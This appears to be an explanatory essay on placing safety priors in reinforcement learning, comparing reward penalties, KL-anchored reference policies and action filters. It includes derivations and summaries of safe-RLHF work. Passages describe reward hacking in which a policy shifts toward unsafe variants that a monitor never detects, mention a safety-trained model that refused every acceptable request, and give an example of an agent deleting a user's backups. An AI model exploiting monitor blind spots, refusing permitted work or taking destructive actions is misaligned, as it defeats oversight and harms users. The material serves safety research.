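# Where to Put Safety Priors in a Learning Agent: Reward, Policy or Action Filter, and What Survives Optimization

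## Three places to put a safety prior, and what it means for one to survive

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Nobody tells it which action was right, but over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that have earned more reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, uses a thermostat as an example. The situation is the temperature of the room, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches at random and the temperature swings wildly. After many attempts, it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

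The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, and gives the probability of each action in each situation. Many agents also keep a *value function*, an estimate of the total future reward to expect from a situation or an action, because the action with the highest immediate reward may lead to less reward later. An agent learns only from what it has tried, so it has to *explore* by taking actions whose results it does not yet know.

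Exploration is harmless in a thermostat, but it may crash a drone into a wall. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the running example of a drone that delivers a package between buildings in wind. Designers often know about such dangers in advance. A *safety prior* is knowledge of this kind that they build into the agent before or while it learns.

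Designers can put a safety prior in three places. The first is the reward, where they subtract a penalty whenever the agent does something dangerous. Constrained reinforcement learning, which caps a separate safety cost, is closely related. The second is the policy, where they start the agent from behaviour that is already safe or penalize it for moving away from such behaviour. The third is an *action filter* between the agent and the world, which leaves the reward and policy unchanged but blocks or replaces unsafe actions, whatever the policy proposes.

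Older classifications divide the field a little differently. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) summarizes a 2015 survey by García and Fernández, who divided safe reinforcement learning into methods that change what the agent optimizes and methods that change how it explores. The *Communications* article lists reward shaping, added cost constraints and blocking. Neither list has a separate category for the starting policy, probably because for a long time agents had little to start from. A standard agent begins with a random policy, as Lambert points out, whereas a language model can already do a great deal before reinforcement learning begins.

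### The stages of language-model training

A language model acquires its behaviour in stages, and a safety prior can enter at any of them. *Pretraining* is by far the largest. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage for one family of open models. *Midtraining* continues with a smaller, more selective set of document-style text, 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3, before the model learns to follow instructions. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually one richer in code, mathematics and instruction-style text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model then imitates good answers to example requests.

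Reinforcement learning usually comes after that. When it is applied to language models, the situation is a prompt, the action is normally a whole response, and one prompt with one response makes a complete episode. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people or other models compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they would prefer. The language model is then trained to score well with the reward model. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. According to Lambert, Tülu 3, an open recipe, uses roughly a million examples for instruction tuning, a million preference pairs, and only about ten thousand prompts for RLVR. More recent recipes use far more computing power for reinforcement learning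 and vary the order of the stages.

The kind of reward a developer uses depends on what a machine can check. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses RLVR because every training prompt had an unambiguous check, so there was no need for a reward model whose noise could dominate the signal. *Rufus-Air* (2026) includes an RLHF stage partly because none of its earlier stages explicitly evaluated the final response for harmful content. Similarly, *f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) assigns mathematics, code and tool use to verifiable rewards, and safety and chat quality to preferences. The safety part of a language model's reward therefore tends to be a learned judgement, which has errors. In either method, the reward is a *proxy reward*, an approximation of what the designers want.

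### One formula for all three placements

Take a single choice in a single situation. Write p₀(a) for the probability that a trusted *reference policy* gives to action a; in language-model training this is often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Write r(a) for the reward of the action, minus any safety penalty. Let f(a) be 1 if the filter allows the action and 0 if it does not. Training looks for the policy q, confined to the allowed actions, that maximizes

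(average reward under q) − β × KL(q ‖ p₀)

The second term is the *KL penalty*. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the average of log(q(a)/p₀(a)) over actions drawn from q. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows large when the new policy often does what the reference would rarely do. The coefficient β sets the price of moving: a large β holds the policy near the reference, a small one frees it to chase reward. The best policy is

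p(a) = f(a) × p₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

Lambert derives the formula without the filter step by step, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, has a shorter proof; adding the filter only narrows the set of actions. First put both terms of the objective under one average, so that the quantity to maximize is the average under q of r(a) − β log(q(a)/p₀(a)). Because r(a) equals β log exp(r(a)/β), this is the same as −β times the average of log[q(a) / (p₀(a) exp(r(a)/β))]. The expression under q(a) is not yet a probability distribution, since its sum over the allowed actions is some number Z rather than one. Dividing it by Z gives exactly the policy p above, and the objective becomes

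β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ p)

The first term does not depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at q = p.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the exponential form from the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics through control theory in the 2000s, and remarks that the literature on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read it as a rule for updating beliefs, in which p₀ is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and p is the posterior. A filter can be read the same way. Their example is a dialogue system that must never curse. Multiplying the prior by 1 for clean text and 0 for text with a curse in it keeps the relative probabilities of all the clean text. The simplest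 way to do this in practice is to discard an unacceptable sample and draw another.

The formula describes filters only if they redraw after blocking an action or remove blocked options before the choice. A filter that substitutes a fixed fallback action, such as braking, moves all the blocked probability onto that action instead. When a choice has later consequences, r(a) must be the action's long-run value minus future KL penalties, not just its immediate reward.

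Because the right-hand side is a product, the three placements can stand in for one another. Subtracting a penalty c from an action's reward multiplies its weight by exp(−c/β). Reducing the action's probability in the reference policy by the same factor has the same effect, as does a soft filter that sets f(a) to that factor, a fraction between 0 and 1. If β is fixed and the optimization is exact, the choice of placement doesn't affect the final behaviour. Placement can matter if β falls, if the safety term is wrong about some cases, if further training changes some parts but not others, or if some parts are missing when the agent is deployed.

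### A worked example

Suppose the reward for an unsafe action is 2 higher than for the safe one, and the reference policy takes the unsafe action 1% of the time. The odds of the unsafe action are then (0.01/0.99) × exp(2/β). Lowering β gives the reward more weight relative to the prior, so with the same prior, the probability of the unsafe action rises from about 7% at β = 1 to about 97% at β = 0.25.

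Adding a penalty of 3 makes the unsafe action earn 1 less than the safe one. The unsafe action then has a probability of 0.37% at β = 1, and it becomes rarer as β falls, because a smaller β amplifies the whole reward, including the penalty.

That result depends on the penalty applying to every unsafe attempt. If it applies to only half of them, the outcome depends on which half. If the monitor (the classifier or judge model that flags bad behaviour) misses half the attempts at random, the average penalty is 1.5 and the unsafe action is ahead again by 0.5. If the monitor always catches one variant of the action and always misses another that is equally common, the missed variant keeps its full advantage of 2.

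| Chance of the unsafe action | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% prior, nothing else | 7% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Prior and a penalty of 3, always applied | 0.37% | 0.02% | 0.00005% |
| Prior and penalty, half the attempts missed at random | 1.6% | 7% | 60% |
| Prior and penalty, one of two variants never seen | 3.8% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| Filter, on and correct | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random misses are easier to compensate for than a blind spot. The penalty of 3 works as long as the monitor catches the unsafe action more than two-thirds of the time, and a larger penalty makes up for a worse monitor. With a blind spot, the policy still takes the unsafe action 94% of the time when β is 0.25, even if the penalty is raised from 3 to 300, because the increase applies only to the variant the policy has already learned to avoid. A filter that misses the same variant does no better.

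*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models how a related case develops during training, with a noisy checker in place of a monitor. When the checker's errors favour bad answers on balance and there is no KL penalty, the policy ends up giving only bad answers. A KL penalty with any weight β above zero prevents this, but as β shrinks towards zero, the policy settles arbitrarily close to giving only bad answers.

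With the same numbers, the three designs can be made equivalent at one value of β, but they don't stay equivalent when β changes. At β = 1, a penalty of 3 multiplies the unsafe action's odds by about 1/20, which leaves its probability at 0.37%. Designers could get the same probability without the penalty by cutting the prior from 1% to 0.05% or by using a soft filter with a factor of 1/20. If β falls to 0.25 and nothing else changes, the probability drops to 0.02% with the penalty but rises to 60% with either of the other two designs.

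### How real training departs from the formula

In practice β can be very small. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study that repeats the later training stages of a small OLMo 2 model, lists a KL coefficient of 0.01 in its RLVR stages, with a reward of ten times the checker's score. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the formula gives a gap of 1,000 in the exponent. A prior of one in a million offsets about 14 of that. The comparison is rough, because the method also rescales rewards within each group of samples and real runs stop far short of the optimum, but it gives an idea of how little effect a reference policy may have if training goes on long enough.

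Lambert reports that the developers of many reasoning models, including Magistral and Skywork OR-1, dropped the KL penalty as runs grew longer and rewards became harder to over-optimize, though most RLHF implementations still used it in 2026. With β at zero, the reference policy matters only as a starting point. It determines what the model samples early on, and therefore which outputs training can initially reinforce or discourage.

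Designers must still choose which policy to freeze as the reference. Usually it is the instruction-tuned model, but Lambert notes that it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Suppose designers run the example at β = 1 with no penalty, adopt the trained policy as the new reference and repeat. Each round multiplies the odds of the unsafe action by e². After four rounds its probability is 97%, the same as after one round at β = 0.25, although no single round moved the policy very far from its reference.

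The formula also assumes that the network can represent the best policy, and Dymetman shows what happens when it cannot. Suppose every acceptable output gets a reward of 1 and every other output gets 0. As β goes to zero, the exact optimum approaches the policy that a filter would produce by removing the unacceptable outputs from the reference policy and keeping the relative proportions of the rest. A network that cannot represent this policy tends to concentrate on a few acceptable outputs instead. In Dymetman's toy case, three of the five possible outputs are acceptable. One candidate policy closely matches the filtered reference but is acceptable only 93% of the time. Another is acceptable 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. At small β, the second scores higher. Caution that depends on the finer proportions of the reference policy, and that the reward does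 not measure, would be lost in the same way.

Deployment removes the reward and the KL penalty from the formula, leaving only their effects on the policy's weights. A penalty that worked remains as a low probability on the actions it penalized. It is then a prior in the policy, and anything that later changes the policy can change it too. A filter can stay in place as a separate component. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a *shield*, a filter that engineers compute from a model of the environment, which is meant to act both during learning and after deployment. Chat services do something looser with classifiers that intercept prompts and responses. Lambert names Llama Guard and WildGuard as examples.

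### Three fates and three pressures

During optimization, a safety prior can *persist*, meaning its effect on behaviour remains; *erode*, meaning the effect fades even though training did not target the prior; or *be exploited*, meaning its errors become a source of reward. The table has a case of each. The penalty that always applies persists. The bare 1% prior erodes because the reward eventually outweighs it. The penalty with a blind spot is exploited because probability moves to the variant that the monitor misses and that still earns reward. This is a form of *reward hacking*, earning a high proxy reward in a way the designers did not intend.

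Erosion and exploitation can look alike, since both may end with the agent often taking the unsafe action, but they need different repairs. A stronger KL penalty or a lower starting probability for the unsafe action can preserve an eroding prior. If the agent is exploiting a prior's errors, those errors need to be fixed, and a larger penalty on the cases the prior already catches won't help.

The outcome also depends on the kind of optimization pressure. The table covers *more optimization of the same reward*, with β falling from left to right. A longer run at the same small β shifts the outcome in the same direction.

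*Later training on another goal* uses a new reward, which may not include the old penalty. The agent trained under the full penalty at β = 1 chooses the unsafe action 0.37% of the time. If that agent is the reference for a second round of training at β = 0.25, on a task that has no penalty and still gives the unsafe action 2 more reward, the rate rises to 92%. If the new task rewards both actions equally, the rate stays at 0.37% under the formula. But a real network uses the same weights in every situation, so training on one task can change behaviour in situations the new reward doesn't cover. The formula treats each choice separately and leaves out this effect, so whether safety training survives a change of goal has to be tested by experiment.

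*Removal of the safeguard* means switching off the monitor or setting f back to 1. While a filter is on and correct, the unsafe action never happens, so we can't tell from the agent's record what probability the policy itself would give it. Until someone removes the filter, an agent that has learned to avoid the action can behave identically in the world to one that proposes it at every step and is blocked each time.

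## The case for putting safety in the reward

An agent that avoids a dangerous action only because a filter blocks it has learned nothing about the danger. It can learn to avoid the action if the reward also measures safety, because reinforcement learning finds policies that earn more reward. Further training should then make the agent safer, and the caution it learns stays in its policy after training ends. In the two-action example, a penalty that always applied was the only safeguard whose effect grew as β fell.

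*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) defends the most thorough version of this view. It relies on Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. On that view, designers who want safety should look for a better reward function before they add separate costs or new training objectives.

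Supporters also hope that rewarded behaviour will spread to situations nobody listed in advance. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report a small example from OpenAI. They ran reinforcement learning on a model using only helpfulness data, with no unsafe requests, and the model still became safer than the supervised model it started from. They guess that the data encouraged politeness, which may go together with safety. OpenAI's beneficial-trait training is based on a similar hope.

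All of this depends on the safety term changing which policy is best, and one well-studied kind of reward term can't do that.

### Shaping rewards and the circling bicycle

Designers often add rewards to speed up learning, a practice called *reward shaping*. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage quoted in lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they report that they first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It was rewarded on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and was not punished on the rest.

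Klassen's slides illustrate the problem with an agent that receives −1 for every step and 100 for reaching the goal. The designers add 3 for each step in the right direction, so a step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1. Any loop with as many steps forward as back therefore has a positive total reward, and without discounting, the agent gets more reward by looping forever than by reaching the goal.

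Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the repair. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the term

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Klassen's version the potentials along the road are 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 at the goal as well. A step forward still earns an extra 3, but a step back now loses 3, and the loop no longer pays.

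The general argument is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because the positive part of each bracket cancels the negative part of the next. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. That number depends on where the agent started and on nothing it did afterwards, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other change can make a worse policy come out on top, unless the designers know something more about the environment.

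This cancellation is awkward for safety. Suppose a designer gives low potential to the states near a cliff edge. The agent loses reward as it approaches the edge and regains it as it backs away, so skirting the edge carries no net penalty. Going over the edge ends the episode, so the potential there has to be zero, as at every other ending. Setting it lower adds a real penalty but gives up the guarantee. A language model's whole episode is a single response, so the shaping terms sum to −Φ(prompt). That sum is the same for a safe answer and an unsafe one, so a pure potential term can't favour either.

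Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed what such a term does instead. His proof concerns Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Take one learner that receives the shaping reward, and a second that receives none but whose estimates all start higher by Φ(s). The first learner's error on a given step is

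r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The second learner's estimates each carry the extra potential, so its error is

r + γ max[Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The two expressions are equal, so given the same experience, both learners make the same corrections and their estimates always differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, and the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on differences between the actions' estimated values, so the two agents behave identically.

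A potential is therefore a first guess about value, which guides the agent early on and is then overwritten by experience. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for exact equivalence unrealistically strict, and some learners that build a model of their environment do learn faster with shaping. But the theorem about the best policy doesn't depend on the equivalence. A safety prior written as a potential is formally part of the reward, but it acts like a starting point, and its influence fades by design. Wiewiora also warns that when initial values are too low, the time to reach a goal even once may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Giving large areas low potentials to mark them as dangerous could therefore produce an agent that learns slowly and ends up no more careful.

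A term that does change the best policy keeps its effect for as long as it stays in the reward, but the agent may exploit it, as the bicycle agent did. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, who build action filters, object in *Safety Through Permissibility* (2024) that adding a safety cost to the reward changes the optimal policy and gives no guarantee for the original problem. Defenders of putting safety in the reward can accept that description, because the term is meant to change the best policy if that policy runs through the danger. They can also prefer penalties to bonuses, since an agent has no reason to collect a penalty, though it may learn to avoid the monitor that triggers one.

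### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty for entering an unsafe state must be large enough to deter the agent but not so large that it slows learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chain of four states in which every move has a reward of −1. From the start, an unsafe end state is one move away and the goal is two. The best policy is to go straight to the unsafe state, because that ends the episode sooner. The goal becomes the better choice only if the reward for entering the unsafe state is below −2. That threshold depends on the distance to the goal, so the designers could not have worked it out from the unsafe state alone.

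Their general answer is the *Minmax penalty*. The reward for entering an unsafe end state should be lower than

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D / C}

R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest ordinary rewards. D, the *diameter*, is the longest expected time to reach an end state from anywhere, under any policy that eventually reaches one. C, the *controllability*, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 in a deterministic task and approaches 0 as outcomes come to depend only on chance. The product (R_min − R_max) × D offsets the most that ordinary rewards could add up to over a long episode. Dividing by C enlarges the penalty when safer actions improve the odds only a little. In the chain, R_min is −1, R_max is 0, D is 2 and C is 1, which gives −2, the threshold found by hand. If moves go wrong a quarter of the time, C falls to 0.5 and the penalty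 doubles for the same diameter.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that with any penalty harsher than the formula's, the best policy minimizes the chance of an unsafe ending, whatever the task's other rewards are. They also state that any milder penalty leaves the best policy unsafe, which is too strong. In their chain experiments, leaving D out of the formula gave a milder penalty that still produced safe policies when the moves were close to random. The formula is better read as giving a sufficient penalty, since a milder one can also work.

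An agent rarely knows D or C, so it estimates the penalty from its own value function. It records the lowest and highest values it has seen and subtracts the highest from the lowest. It uses the result, or the lowest ordinary reward if that is lower, as the reward whenever it enters an unsafe state. If the environment is unpredictable and the agent keeps entering unsafe states, its value estimates fall and the penalty grows.

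The first test was a small grid with lava, where random moves replaced a quarter of the agent's own. Of the fixed penalties tested, which ranged from 0 to −5, small ones produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. In the harder test, a simulated robot had to reach goals among obstacles, and any collision ended the episode. The standard algorithm TRPO and two constrained methods with their cost limit set to zero all earned high rewards but kept colliding. TRPO with the learned penalty collided far less but earned somewhat lower returns because it took more cautious routes.

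The method has limits that affect how well it supports putting safety in the reward. It covers only unsafe states that end an episode, and it treats them all as equally bad. The agent also gets no warning, because the penalty arrives only when it enters an unsafe state. That is harmless in a simulator, but a real delivery drone would have to crash to learn from the penalty.

### A limit with an adjustable price

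Constrained reinforcement learning lets designers say how much harm they will tolerate and leaves the size of the penalty to the training process. Besides the reward, every action has a cost, and the problem becomes

maximize J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

where J_R is the average total reward, J_C the average total cost and d the limit. The usual method turns this into a single objective,

J_R − λ(J_C − d)

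in which λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps. The policy takes a step towards a higher value of the objective at the current price, and then λ moves by an amount proportional to J_C − d, without going below zero. While the policy breaks the limit the price rises, and once the policy is comfortably within it the price falls.

If each unsafe action in the two-action example counts as one violation, and violations are limited to 0.1% of actions, the multiplier settles at about 2.58 when β = 0.25. If a new task then raises the advantage of the unsafe action from 2 to 5, the fixed penalty of 3, which was more than enough before, leaves the agent choosing the unsafe action about 97% of the time. A multiplier would rise to about 5.58 and hold the rate at 0.1%. A fixed penalty of 5.58 would work equally well, but someone would have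 to know to choose that value.

The position paper *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) argues that the hard part in practice is choosing the penalty. In one of its experiments, none of the penalties tried hit a target of 70%. Each either missed the constraint or overshot it and lost accuracy, while the multiplier reached the target across a wide range of step sizes. The paper notes that a fixed penalty is a multiplier with a step size of zero.

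Unlike a large fixed penalty, the limit leads the best policy to use its whole allowance of unsafe actions when they earn more, so the designers should expect as much harm as they allowed. The limit also applies only to measured harm. If a monitor misses half of the unsafe actions at random, the multiplier settles where the measured rate is 0.1% and the true rate is 0.2%, which is tolerable. If the monitor never detects one of two equally common variants, the measured rate is still 0.1% but the true rate is about 94%.

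### Safety rewards for language models

In 2023, *Safe RLHF*, by Dai, Pan and colleagues, applied the multiplier to language models by combining constrained reinforcement learning with RLHF. Crowdworkers compared answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Separating the questions raised agreement between workers to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, from 61.65% for a single overall preference. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and safety labels trained a cost model, whose output is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

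Ideally the cost would stay below zero for every answer, but reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. Many harmless answers can therefore offset a few very harmful ones. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. The multiplier can't be credited with all of this improvement, because each round also added new preference data, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had collected by attacking the model.

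A comparison with fixed weights better isolates the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues subtracted the cost from the reward using seven different weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge. They tested only seven weights, so one in between might have come closer.

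Later work has mostly tried to tighten the constraint or move it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that take images. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal assurance that the trained model meets its limit, and aims for one that holds with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) freezes the model's weights and balances reward against cost during generation. Because the model itself learns nothing, this design loses one of the main attractions of a safety reward.

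OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, dealt with a different weakness, the vagueness of the safety judgement. Mu and colleagues had first trained a reward model on human safety ratings in the ordinary way. The resulting language model refused every acceptable request in their evaluation set, and so got a perfect safety score. They corrected the data, but they also built a reward that states the desired behaviour in small pieces. A grader model answers yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it contains a short apology, whether it refuses and whether it is judgmental towards the user. The total reward is

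helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where each φ is the probability of a "yes", or of a combination of answers that makes a response ideal or unacceptable, and each w is a weight. There are about twenty such features for each type of request.

The weights, like any penalty, have to be the right size. To set them, Mu and colleagues generated four responses to each prompt, from ideal to unacceptable, and fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked the responses correctly. Because there are so few weights, the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The only human-labeled data were 518 responses used to tune the grader's questions.

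| Reward used in training | Responses without disallowed content | Acceptable requests not refused | Responses to unsafe WildChat prompts without disallowed content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Helpfulness and human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Human evaluators produced the first two columns. The last column comes from automatic grading of answers to unsafe prompts in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. That grader used the same kind of questions as the training reward, which may inflate the rule-based model's score, though Llama Guard 2, an outside classifier, scored the model at 95%. Training with the rules produced a slightly less safe model than training with the human data, but avoided most of the needless refusals. The results depended heavily on the grader. The largest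 grader answered the questions correctly 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%, and models trained with weaker graders refused more.

Reasoning models now commonly go through supervised training on safe examples, then RLVR with an automatic safety check in the reward. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version. For a harmful prompt, the reward is 1 if a guard model judges the answer safe and 0 otherwise. For a harmless prompt, the answer must be safe and not a refusal. Helpfulness adds no reward on a harmful prompt, so no penalty is needed to outweigh it. The training mix also contains 3,000 mathematics problems to preserve general reasoning.

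The algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer in a group is safe, all the scores are equal and that prompt has no effect on the policy. A safety reward of this kind corrects unsafe answers but adds no further safety margin once the model stops producing them.

Training with this reward cut a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's rate of harmful answers to direct requests from 41.2% to zero on one benchmark. On Fortress, a set of disguised requests that was not in the training data, the rate fell from 52.6% to 12.2%. A different guard model from the one used in training judged these answers, so the gain isn't just a result of fitting the training guard's judgments. The model also became slightly more willing to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous. The effect on reasoning varied. Accuracy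 on a standard mathematics set rose by 1.6 points for this model, but accuracy on competition problems fell by 6.7 points, and by 16.6 for an 8-billion-parameter model.

So the safety reward generalized only partly. Against an attack that manipulates the model's reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter model still failed 96% of the time, compared with 100% before training. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to give safe answers without learning what makes an answer safe, so they asked the models to judge whether given answers were safe. Reinforcement learning raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on this test only from 71.1 to 73.4 out of 100, and the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 71.6 to 64.7. When they first trained the models to criticize their own answers, the scores rose to about 89. Applying the same safety reward after that training cut the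 larger model's failure rate against the reasoning attack to 62%.

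## The case for putting safety in the starting policy

A safety reward covers only the harms that somebody thought to measure. If designers penalize a delivery drone only for hitting buildings, the penalty won't teach it to avoid washing lines, dogs or people leaning out of windows. A drone that starts out imitating experienced pilots avoids all of these because the pilots did, even though nobody listed them. Defenders of putting safety in the starting policy therefore want to begin training from a policy that people already trust and penalize the agent for every departure from it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) named *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* after this principle, though they argue that it becomes unreliable when the base policy only predicts what a trusted one would do.

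The first RLHF experiments on language models already relied on the starting policy to supply qualities that raters weren't asked to judge. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. They asked raters to judge style and used the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, since the original model could already manage both. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Like safety, coherence is hard to write down as a reward, and people notice it mostly when it is missing.

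### A starting point and an anchor

Discussions of this placement often conflate two designs. A trusted policy can serve as a *starting point*, supplying only the initial weights. Any later update may then overwrite it, because the objective does not penalize departures from it. It can also serve as an *anchor*, with a frozen copy kept in the objective throughout training, so that departures are penalized as heavily at the last step as at the first.

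Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) made this distinction in *Sequence Tutor*, which brought the anchor to neural networks that generate sequences. Earlier work on translation and dialogue had pretrained a network on data and then let reinforcement learning overwrite what it had learned. That is tolerable if the reward describes the whole task, but their reward was for obeying some rules of music theory, which capture only part of what makes a tune good. So they kept a fixed copy of their original network, which was trained on melodies, and penalized the new one for diverging from it. Listeners found the new network's melodies more pleasing than the original's.

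The method came from KL control, a branch of control theory. *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* describes a version that penalizes the divergence between a system's controlled and uncontrolled motion. Jaques and colleagues replaced the uncontrolled system with a pretrained network, and Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty to RLHF.

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end up at very different distances from the original model. In some experiments they therefore set a target distance and let β vary, raising it by up to 2% per step when the policy was farther away than the target and lowering it by up to 2% when it was closer. β then works much like the multiplier in constrained reinforcement learning, except that the constraint is on distance from the original model instead of harm.

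An anchor also has to stay fixed, as the earlier example of a repeatedly updated reference showed. Cha and Cho (2025) point out in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* that PPO, the standard algorithm of early RLHF, originally compared each policy with the one just before it, whereas RLHF compares every policy with the initial supervised model.

The move away from the KL penalty has since spread from reasoning models to agents. Lambert's 2026 lecture, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, reports that the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up reinforcement learning and that the recipe for Kimi K3 has no reference policy. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-authors found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0. They worry most about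 drift between the policy in training and the slightly different copy that generates its samples. Even without a penalty, though, on-policy training tends to produce a policy close to the one it started from.

### Where the reward has nothing to add

Korbak and colleagues interpret KL-penalized training as Bayesian updating. Without the penalty, if one text scores higher than every other, the best policy produces only that text. This would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration, because the objective does not reward preserving anything about the original model. With the penalty, they argue, training is better described as *variational inference*, a standard way of approximating a Bayesian posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the result for an agent's whole trajectory, so the prior can cover a long course of action as well as a single answer.

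Putting safety in the starting policy is attractive because it still has an effect when the reward doesn't distinguish safe behavior from unsafe behavior. If two responses earn the same reward, the factor exp(r/β) is the same for both, so their relative odds stay as they were in the reference policy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) prove this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* and note that it holds however small β is. They consider it a drawback, because training never makes a rare correct answer more likely than a common one with the same reward, but a safety designer may well want this property. Suppose a coding agent can fix a bug in two ways that both pass the tests, one of which also deletes the user's backups, and the reference policy is a thousand times more likely to choose the harmless fix. At the optimum, the trained agent is still a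 thousand times more likely to choose it, even though the reward includes no penalty for deleting backups.

A real training run may not reach that optimum. The Bayesian reading distinguishes choosing a bad target from failing to reach a good one. Korbak and colleagues concede that it does not explain why the reward in one set of RLHF experiments grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, and that it offers little help in choosing settings such as β.

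### The price of overcoming a prior

When the unsafe action does earn more, its advantage has to outweigh the prior. Take one unsafe action and one safe alternative. Let p be the reference policy's probability for the unsafe action and q its probability under the best policy. At the optimum, reward minus KL charge must be equal for the two actions, since otherwise shifting a little probability from one to the other would improve the objective:

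r(unsafe) − β log(q/p) = r(safe) − β log((1−q)/(1−p))

Rearranging gives the reward advantage that moves the unsafe action from p to q:

β × [log(q/(1−q)) − log(p/(1−p))]

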